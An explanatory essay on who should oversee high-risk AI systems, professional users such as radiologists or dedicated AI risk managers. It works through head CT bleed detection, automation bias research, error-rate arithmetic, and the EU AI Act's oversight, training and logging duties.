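# Who can oversee high-risk AI: professional users or dedicated AI risk managers

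## What it means to oversee an AI tool, and who could do it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may cause. Laws and employers mostly give this work to professional users, people who use an AI tool in an occupation they trained for, such as doctors, engineers, recruiters and loan officers. An organisation can also employ an AI risk manager, whose main job is to assess, monitor and limit the risks of its AI systems. Which of them is better placed to oversee a system depends on what the work involves.

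A radiologist in an emergency department reads computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. An AI tool analyses each scan for bleeding inside the skull before she opens it. If the tool finds signs of a bleed, it moves the scan up her worklist, marks the suspect region and displays a probability score. She examines the images and signs a report. She goes from using the tool to overseeing it when she checks whether its output is right for this patient and overrules it if it is not, for instance by deleting a false finding from a draft report.

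Overseeing the tool also means noticing when its performance declines, which is hard to do from her desk. Suppose the hospital replaced a scanner in March, and the tool has missed more small bleeds since. Nobody could tell this from a single scan. Someone has to compare several hundred scans from before and after the change, and have the power to switch the tool off.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build a general framework for oversight and apply it to this same use of head CT. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, catching an error by luck doesn't count, and an organisation has to name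 the overseers and train them. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature under every report doesn't by itself prove that oversight is effective.

The user and the overseer can be different people. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mental health chatbot, where the patient is the user and the overseers are staff who watch the conversations for signs of danger. In the head CT case, one person holds both roles.

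### Single cases and whole systems

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm, and in the hospital the reporting radiologist does this. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and the system's designers look for recurring errors across many cases, and they can retrain, restrict or suspend the tool. In compliance oversight, compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators enforce legal and contractual duties. In the worked example, a radiologist corrects one report, a safety officer notices a pattern in such corrections, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the vendor.

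Two levels of oversight are enough for deciding who should do the work. Case-level oversight means checking single AI outputs as they arrive, with the power to overrule them. System-level oversight means checking an AI system's behaviour over many cases, with the power to restrict, change or stop it. The systemic and compliance layers are both system-level, since they rely mainly on accumulated evidence and can change the conditions under which the tool runs.

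The scanner example is a case of drift, a change in an AI system's accuracy over time as data, patients, applicants or conditions change. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists its usual causes in radiology: new patient populations, new imaging hardware, and revised diagnostic criteria or reporting standards. A radiologist is unlikely to notice during any one shift that a tool's error rate has risen from 5% to 8%. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiology tools commonly run unmonitored after deployment. Where hospitals do check, radiologists usually have to label old scans by hand, which is slow, so most checks cover only a small subset of scans.

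### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer must be able to change what the system does or causes, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Gaube and colleagues turn the first two conditions into practical questions. Does the information reach the overseer in time? Can the overseer notice the relevant part and interpret it correctly? Does the overseer have the authority and skill to act, and is there an action that would work in the time available?

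Even good information can leave errors undetected and raise false alarms. Fang and colleagues trained five extra models to detect bleeding and compared their results with a commercial tool's on 2,919 head CT studies. The tool was wrong on 592 studies, and at least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of these, which would have given a radiologist some warning. But at least one model also disagreed on 848 studies where the tool was right, so about two in three such warnings would have been false. All five models agreed with the tool on the remaining 138 errors. Most of these were very faint bleeds or features that closely resemble bleeding, and a radiologist would presumably find many of them hard too.

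It is hard to notice failures when little happens for long periods. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, collects failures of this kind in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). One is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

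People who oversee an AI tool often lack both the authority and the time to do it properly. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Incentives can also weaken oversight. In the Australian welfare agency's "Robodebt" scheme, staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices, but management targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees passed them on without a proper review.

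Checking also takes time from other work. In one study covered by the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read scans that the AI had wrongly flagged for bleeding.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these conditions into practical rules, with separate ones for users and for the operators who supervise a system. Users need training on known failure cases and expertise in their field. Operators need a workload limit for each shift, no competing tasks during oversight, override buttons within easy reach, and the authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. Under the checklist, an organisation also should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

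### Automation bias

An overseer who has all of this may still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers documented it in aviation long before current AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that it has interacting technical, psychological, social and organisational causes. They therefore doubt the approach of the EU's AI Act, which asks providers to help overseers stay aware of the bias. Warning overseers about the bias does little to fix a badly designed screen or an unmanageable caseload.

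The bias is also hard to prove. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decisions, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, and treats this as a classic case of the bias. Frequent agreement is weak evidence, though, because people should agree with a tool when it is right. Proving bias requires knowing how they behaved when it was wrong, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that many decisions have no known correct answer to compare with.

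### When review reduces errors

Where the correct answer is known, some simple arithmetic shows whether a reviewer helps. Let e be the AI's error rate. Let m be the wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer lets through. Let f be the wrong-override rate, the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision. Then:

final error rate = e × m + (1 − e) × f

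The first term counts the tool's errors that remain after review, and the second counts errors that the reviewer adds. The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong output produces the right decision, which is true for a yes-or-no finding such as bleeding but not always for a treatment plan.

In 1,000 scans with e = 5%, m = 50% and f = 2%, the tool gets 50 wrong and the radiologist catches half of these, leaving 25 errors. She also wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 19 errors. The total is 44, compared with 50 if there were no reviewer. If f rises to 3%, she adds 28.5 errors on average instead of 19, and the total rises to 53.5, which is worse than having no reviewer. With these values of e and m, the break-even point is f = 2.6%, or about one wrong override in every 38 correct outputs.

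| AI error rate (e) | Wrong-acceptance rate (m) | Wrong-override rate (f) | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2% | 50 | 44 |
| 5% | 50% | 3% | 50 | 53.5 |
| 5% | 30% | 3% | 50 | 43.5 |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 10 | 24.8 |
| 20% | 50% | 2% | 200 | 116 |

The more accurate the tool, the fewer wrong overrides a reviewer can make before she adds more errors than she corrects. The same radiologist more than doubles the number of errors when the tool's error rate is 1%, but removes 84 errors when it is 20%.

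Both ends of that range are relevant to head CT. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya et al., 2025) cites one tool that finds 92% of bleeds and correctly clears 96% of scans without a bleed. If 150 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, it misses 12 bleeds and raises 34 false alarms, an error rate of 4.6%. The commercial tool that Fang and colleagues tested was wrong on 20% of their scans. A hospital therefore needs to know the error rate on its own patients before it can judge how useful review would be.

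The more suspicious reviewer in the third row of the table catches more of the tool's errors (m falls from 50% to 30%) but also distrusts more correct outputs (f rises from 2% to 3%), so her overall result barely changes. Greater suspicion tends to lower m and raise f. To lower both, the reviewer has to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

The share of outputs that people accept is a poor measure of oversight because it doesn't show whether the outputs they reject are the incorrect ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which outputs they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect outputs over-reliance and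 rejecting correct ones under-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed bleed can kill a patient, while a false alarm may only add some reading time. A hospital might therefore reasonably keep a reviewer who adds errors overall but prevents missed bleeds. The hospital can run the calculation separately for each kind of error.

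### Three positions

One position is that professional users can oversee their tools if they have suitable training and working conditions. The best argument for it is that only someone who can read scans can catch a wrong reading, and that the radiologist is there before the harm occurs. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* favours this arrangement. It cites the comparison by Khoruzhaya and colleagues, in which radiologists using AI were more accurate overall than radiologists or AI alone and missed fewer clinically significant bleeds.

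Critics reply that such results may not hold once the tools improve. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. A doctor who always preferred her own judgement would be wrong twice as often as the tool, so she has to know when to overrule it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that people maintain this skill through practice, but AI now does the work they would have practised on. On that view, a radiologist who is fit to oversee the tool this year may be less fit in five years.

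A second position holds that oversight needs specialists. Individual users cannot see drift, rarely have the power to withdraw a tool, and have patients waiting. Ditz and colleagues note that an overseer can learn to detect AI failures without being an expert in the task itself. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that hospitals make someone clearly responsible for monitoring and set "stop rules" for when a tool must go out of use. Sterz and colleagues describe a related argument by the researcher Ben Green, who wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. This moves the burden from the individual to the organisation, but does not by itself require a new profession. In the head CT case, however, an AI risk manager with no medical training cannot tell a faint bleed from a harmless calcification,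 and a monthly review comes too late to help the patient being scanned.

The remaining position is to split the work, so that professional users oversee individual cases and specialists oversee the system. Gaube and colleagues describe medical examples of this split, as do Ditz and colleagues. Splitting the work answers the most obvious objection to each of the other two positions, but it creates handovers between users and specialists. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring tool, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

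The two levels also rely on some of the same evidence. A specialist who looks for drift in pooled records may depend on radiologists' corrections. If automation bias leads the radiologists to accept the tool's errors, the records do not show those errors, and the tool appears to be working well. The specialist then needs some readings that the AI has not influenced, for example from radiologists who read a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's output.

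## How the EU AI Act assigns oversight and training

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides responsibility for human oversight between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the head CT example, the provider is the company that sells the tool and the deployer is the hospital. A deployer can also be an individual, under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A doctor who runs her own practice could therefore be a deployer, but a radiologist employed by a hospital is not.

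The oversight duties cover only high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or asylum. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, regulated under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. A head CT tool would normally be in this second group because it is a medical device. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk.

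These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A recruiter's screening tool will therefore come under the rules eight months before a radiologist's. Many tools may stay outside the rules for longer, because a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

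### What the provider must build in

Article 14, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must fit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

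Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do.

| Provision | What overseers must be able to do | Example for a head CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that the tool tends to miss faint bleeds, and notice if it misses more after a scanner change |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Search the images just as carefully when the tool has marked nothing |
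| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a probability score of 0.7 means for the hospital's own patients |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Delete a false finding from the draft report |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Switch the tool off and return to the ordinary worklist |

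Resisting over-reliance, interpreting a score and overriding a finding are part of case-level oversight. Monitoring for unexpected performance and halting the system belong mostly to system-level oversight. The article refers to "natural persons" in the plural and requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so one person need not have all five. A hospital could have radiologists correct findings and a safety officer monitor for drift.

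Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because two reviewers who each accept 20% of false matches will both accept only 4% if their errors are independent. But the second check adds almost nothing if the people being compared look so alike that the same false matches fool both reviewers. Although a false match can have very serious consequences in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law can waive the rule in these areas as disproportionate.

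### What the deployer must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must choose overseers with the "necessary" competence, training and authority, and give them the "necessary support". The article does not set a qualification, a number of training hours or a maximum workload. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on the obligations of providers and deployers.

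The EDPS makes more concrete suggestions about training in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Overseers should learn how the system works, see examples of its failures and practise responding to them. They should also know which actions they can take and whether a false positive or a false negative would do more harm. Where a decision has no objectively correct answer, they need criteria for judging it. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. It also suggests that overseers could record their own decision before seeing the system's, if the task is not urgent. This would take more time, which an employer would have to plan for as part of the "necessary support".

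Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. This is system-level oversight, and the organisation needs a way to do it even if users do all the case-level work. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. That minimum may be too short to detect drift. If a hospital replaced a scanner in March and kept logs for only six months, by October it would have none from before the change.

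The Act does not specify which employees should do any of this. Article 26(3) preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. A hospital could choose the reporting radiologist, a senior colleague, a specialist team or some combination. So the Act doesn't require the end user to be the overseer or require anyone to employ an AI risk manager. But the provider's instructions limit this freedom. If they require a qualified radiologist to confirm every finding, the hospital cannot give that task to a data analyst. The rules are more specific for companies that build general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) states that these companies must allocate four defined risk responsibilities.

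Employers will probably often choose overseers from the people they already employ. McClune (2026) complains in the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody says exactly who the overseer is, and expects many companies to use existing staff or bring back former employees as contractors. The Act allows this if the person meets the conditions in Article 26(2). A recruiter who lacks the authority to reject an AI tool's ranking of applicants, or the time to read their applications, does not meet them.

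### AI literacy before and after the 2026 amendment

Unlike Articles 14 and 26, Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

Article 4 originally required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. Since 27 July 2026, it has required them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and it explicitly does not require them to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Organisations must still consider these people's knowledge, experience and training, the context of use, and the people on whom they will use the system.

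The amendment kept the employer's duty, although some summaries say it was removed. Osborne Clarke's copy shows the deleted and inserted text together, and "shall take measures" appears in both. The summaries' mistake may come from the Commission's proposal of November 2025, which would have replaced the duty with a mandate for the Commission and member states to encourage literacy. Cuatrecasas explains that Parliament rejected this proposal, and the final text closely follows Parliament's wording.

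In practice, compliance now depends more on what the employer does than on what its staff learn. An employer that gives its recruiters a suitable course can comply even if some of them learn little from it, but an employer that does nothing is in breach. The European Union argues in the amendment's recitals that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

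The amendment did not change Article 14 or Article 26. When the high-risk duties begin, overseers of high-risk systems will still need the "necessary" competence and training, which is a stricter standard than support for literacy. An engineer who uses an ordinary coding assistant will usually have only Article 4's weaker protection. Even good literacy training may not be enough for oversight, because someone can know that a tool makes mistakes and still fail to recognise one. Researchers have begun to test this in trials with physicians.

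### The uneven duty to prevent automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier write that, as far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias. They argue that it gives the duty to address automation bias to the wrong organisation, or at least to only one of the two that can address it. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the bias and many of its causes occur at the deployer's workplace.

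The research they review links automation bias to tiredness, personality, training, workload, task complexity, accountability and the social environment, and to the screen's design and the information on it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift and whether anyone discourages her from overriding the tool.

The best reply is that Article 26(2) already covers the deployer's part. Laux and Ruschemeier partly agree, finding it plausible that Articles 14 and 26 together require deployers, too, to enable awareness of automation bias wherever they control its causes. But Article 26 does not mention automation bias, so a court would have to accept this interpretation. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that awareness is too narrow a goal, because reducing the workload can make the bias less likely without raising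 awareness of it.

Another problem is that Article 14 names only automation bias, so it covers the error formula's wrong acceptances but not its wrong overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a provider could comply by making overseers more suspicious, for example by displaying doubts about the system's own output. If overseers then rejected too many correct outputs, this would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted wrong overrides in order to protect human autonomy, since a person who wrongly rejects an output has at least made the decision herself. That may be defensible in a court or a welfare office, but in head CT a radiologist could dismiss a bleed that the tool had correctly found.

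The bias can also affect systems that fall outside these duties. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the Annex III areas if they pose no significant risk, which the provider assesses itself. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer even to a system that is only meant to support them. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

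Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and hold both providers and deployers responsible. The requirements could then improve as the evidence does. The proposal leaves open what a hospital should do now because, as they acknowledge, the causes of automation bias and its remedies are still uncertain.

### Why procedure is easier to check than effectiveness

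An inspector can easily confirm that a hospital has named an overseer, that she attended a course and that the tool has a stop button, but it is much harder to find out whether she would notice a wrong output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists of this kind with experiments that measure whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly. Checklists need few resources, but an organisation can pass one without effective oversight. Experiments provide real evidence of whether oversight works, but they need specialist staff, their results may not apply to other workplaces, and they may need repeating after a software update or a change of personnel.

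To estimate a radiologist's wrong-acceptance rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, a hospital would need to see how she responds to about 96 wrong outputs if the true rate is about 50%. With a tool that is wrong on 5% of scans, she would have to read about 1,920 scans to encounter that many, and someone would need to establish the correct answer for each. The hospital could shorten the test by planting known errors among her scans, but if she realised this she might check more carefully than on a normal shift.

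Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This is a sensible way to limit the cost, but a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, since a hospital can tick every box while its radiologists approve whatever the tool suggests. It would be safer to choose at least some test sites by the harm an undetected error could do. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards.

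Some decisions have no agreed correct answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably judge the process fair. EU discrimination law has also relied less on such statistics than on context. An overseer therefore can't tell from the provider's threshold alone whether the result is lawful.

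It would be equally hard to prove in court that automation bias caused a particular error. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision rarely reveals a bias, and that recreating the situation as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and records. Time stamps could help by showing, for example, that a recruiter approved 200 rankings in ten minutes, which would be enough to cast doubt on the quality of her review without an experiment.

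Data protection law comes closer to testing whether the human made a difference. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's decision depended decisively on the agency's automated score, even though a person formally had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under this test.

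### Who takes the blame

The AI Act places oversight duties on organisations, but the person who signs the report can still face a negligence claim, professional discipline or dismissal under national law and workplace rules, even though she may have had little chance of catching the error. In the study by Fang and colleagues, some of the head CT tool's errors were also missed by all five comparison models. A radiologist who signed off one of those errors might be the most obvious person to blame even if she had been careful.

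The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technological system. The EDPS compares this to the label "pilot error" in aviation, which can hide poor training, badly designed controls or pressure from the airline. The EDPS recommends that if a controller misses an alert, investigators ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

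An experiment suggests that people's sense of responsibility depends on whether they have a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to it. Those with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so even a choice between two actions preserved their sense of responsibility.

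The participants were not trained overseers, nothing real was at stake, and feeling responsible is not the same as being legally liable. But the result fits the view, which Faas and colleagues take from philosophy, that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she helped cause it and understood the situation well enough. An overseer who can only click "approve" hardly meets these conditions. Employers might still have a reason to restrict choices, because participants who had only one available action, which was the correct one in the first nine emergencies, made better decisions than the other participants.

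The law on compensation is also changing. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which lets courts presume that a product was defective in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This may help an injured patient claim against the manufacturer, but it does not determine whether the radiologist was also negligent.

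### Would larger penalties make oversight better?

Bauer also offers a formal model of penalties for failed oversight. The penalties in it are contractual payments by a firm that sells human backup for AI work, and they do not fall on individual overseers. A client cannot see whether the firm's experts could really step in if the AI failed. The firm can make its promise credible by agreeing to pay if the work fails, but it pays only when the client can prove the failure. For the client to recover its loss on average, the payment must be large enough to make up for the failures that it cannot prove:

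required payment ÷ value of the work = 1 ÷ [p × (1 − s)]

Here p is the probability of proving a failure before accounting for shared errors, and s is how much that probability falls when the AI that checks the work shares errors with the AI that produced it. If p is 85% and the two share no errors, the firm must promise about 1.2 times the value of the work. If p stays the same and s is 40%, the firm must promise almost twice the value.

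Courts may refuse to enforce such a large payment. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, an English court can enforce a payment above the actual loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts will treat preserving human backup as a legitimate interest only if payments of the size the market expects would distinguish capable firms from incapable ones, so expectations reinforce themselves. In his calibration for England, if the market expects courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, the figure rises towards four times. If the market expects less, the figure falls to ordinary compensation, and no firm can use a payment to prove its ability. Withdrawing insurance for long enough could cause such a fall, and restoring the insurance would not reverse it.

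Bauer had a computer check the central mathematical argument, so the remaining question is whether its assumptions are realistic. He knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest, and he calibrated the main values instead of estimating them from observed cases. The tipping point also depends on the assumption that courts enforce a recognised clause at the maximum size the law allows. Bauer shows that the tipping point would disappear if courts enforced the clause only at the size the market expected.

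His assumption that firms maintain human ability only when a contract makes it profitable seems the least realistic for professional work. A hospital also needs competent radiologists because licensing rules require them and scanners and software break down. Article 26(2) will add a legal duty to assign competent overseers. A court could find a legitimate interest in any of these, whatever the market expects.

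The model gives little support for penalising individual professionals. A firm can choose whether to offer a guarantee, charge for it and hire more staff to reduce its risk. An employed radiologist can usually do none of these. If she is punished for accepting wrong outputs but not for rejecting correct ones, her safest course is to override more often. Suppose this reduces her wrong-acceptance rate from 50% to 30% but raises her wrong-override rate from 2% to 5%. With a tool that is wrong on 5% of 1,000 scans, total errors rise from 44 to 62.5, compared with 50 if nobody reviewed the tool's outputs.

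Defenders of personal responsibility reply that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. This argument has some merit, since Laux and Ruschemeier include accountability among the factors that affect automation bias, and Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include wanting to reduce the risk. An overseer who could never face consequences might become as careless as the Robodebt staff.

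This reply is strongest where the overseer had the information, time and authority to prevent the error. It is reasonable to hold a radiologist responsible for signing a report without opening the images, but much less reasonable to blame her for missing a faint bleed that most of her colleagues would also have missed, or a pattern of errors visible only across hundreds of scans. Responsibility to an employer can also work against the people oversight should protect. In a Commission experiment on hiring and lending, professionals tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

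Blame can weaken system-level oversight too, because a radiologist who expects punishment for accepting a wrong output has a reason not to report the mistake. The EDPS therefore recommends looking across the whole organisation for the causes of a failure and encouraging open reporting. A hospital could do both and still discipline someone who deliberately skipped a check.

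## Whether radiologists and pathologists catch wrong AI readings

Medical imaging offers some of the best measurements of how often professionals accept wrong AI outputs, because a biopsy or later follow-up can usually establish the correct answer. In a 2023 experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the AI suggestion was wrong. In a 2026 trial, wrong AI predictions did harm in 12 of 5,264 readings. Much of the difference between these results comes from how often the AI was wrong and what the researchers counted as harm.

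### Planted errors in mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram in advance and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

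| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced, who were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. But even the very experienced group's accuracy was 37 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with correct ones.

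The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged on their own. They also disagreed with the reference rating on about one in five mammograms when the suggestion was correct, and a one-category difference does not always change what happens to the patient. The tool was simulated, so its errors cannot show where a real tool goes wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of an effect.

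A later simulation in Milan used subtler errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with and without a real AI tool, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the tool's recommendations by one category. A summary of the study, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, reports automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases, most often among the least experienced radiologists. The figure fell to about 17% when the tool also showed a heatmap of the areas behind its recommendation.

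### False alarms and missed cancers

Real tools make two kinds of error, and experience seems to protect much better against one of them. Kim, Schramm and colleagues studied false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025). Nine radiologists in Munich each read 20 brain-vessel scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery wall. They read every scan once with a commercial AI tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans contained at least one false AI finding, all of them the tool's own mistakes. The researchers first showed the radiologists five cases that the tool had got right.

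Three of the radiologists were residents with less than a year of neuroradiology experience. They rated the falsely flagged spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. That count of "certainly normal" readings fell less for the three board-certified radiologists, from 18 to 14, and stayed at 19 for the three board-certified neuroradiologists. Neither of these two groups significantly changed its follow-up advice.

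The residents also gained the most from the tool. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Everyone read faster, and the average time per scan fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A hospital might accept some extra MRI scans for these gains, but ordinary practice would produce more of them per aneurysm found than this study did, because only about 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Among 1,000 people, a tool that was 95% accurate both on people with an aneurysm and on people without one would flag 19 real aneurysms and 49 false ones.

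Some radiologists deferred to the AI deliberately. Two told Kim and colleagues that for legal reasons they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. More training in reading scans would not change that. Many of the radiologists also assumed that the maker had tuned the tool to miss very little, and worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. The researchers chose scans based on what the AI had found in them, so they could not test whether that confidence was justified.

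A Nottingham study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did test missed findings. Its 10 readers, from the NHS breast screening programme, had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 false alarms. The median reader found 71% of the missed cancers without AI and 39% with it.

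False alarms had the opposite effect. The readers correctly cleared 21% of the normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked when they read them without AI, and 39% when they read them with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such mammogram, which six of the ten readers wrongly marked without AI. The tool put three marks on it, with suspicion scores between 10 and 35 out of 100, and only two readers then marked it. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

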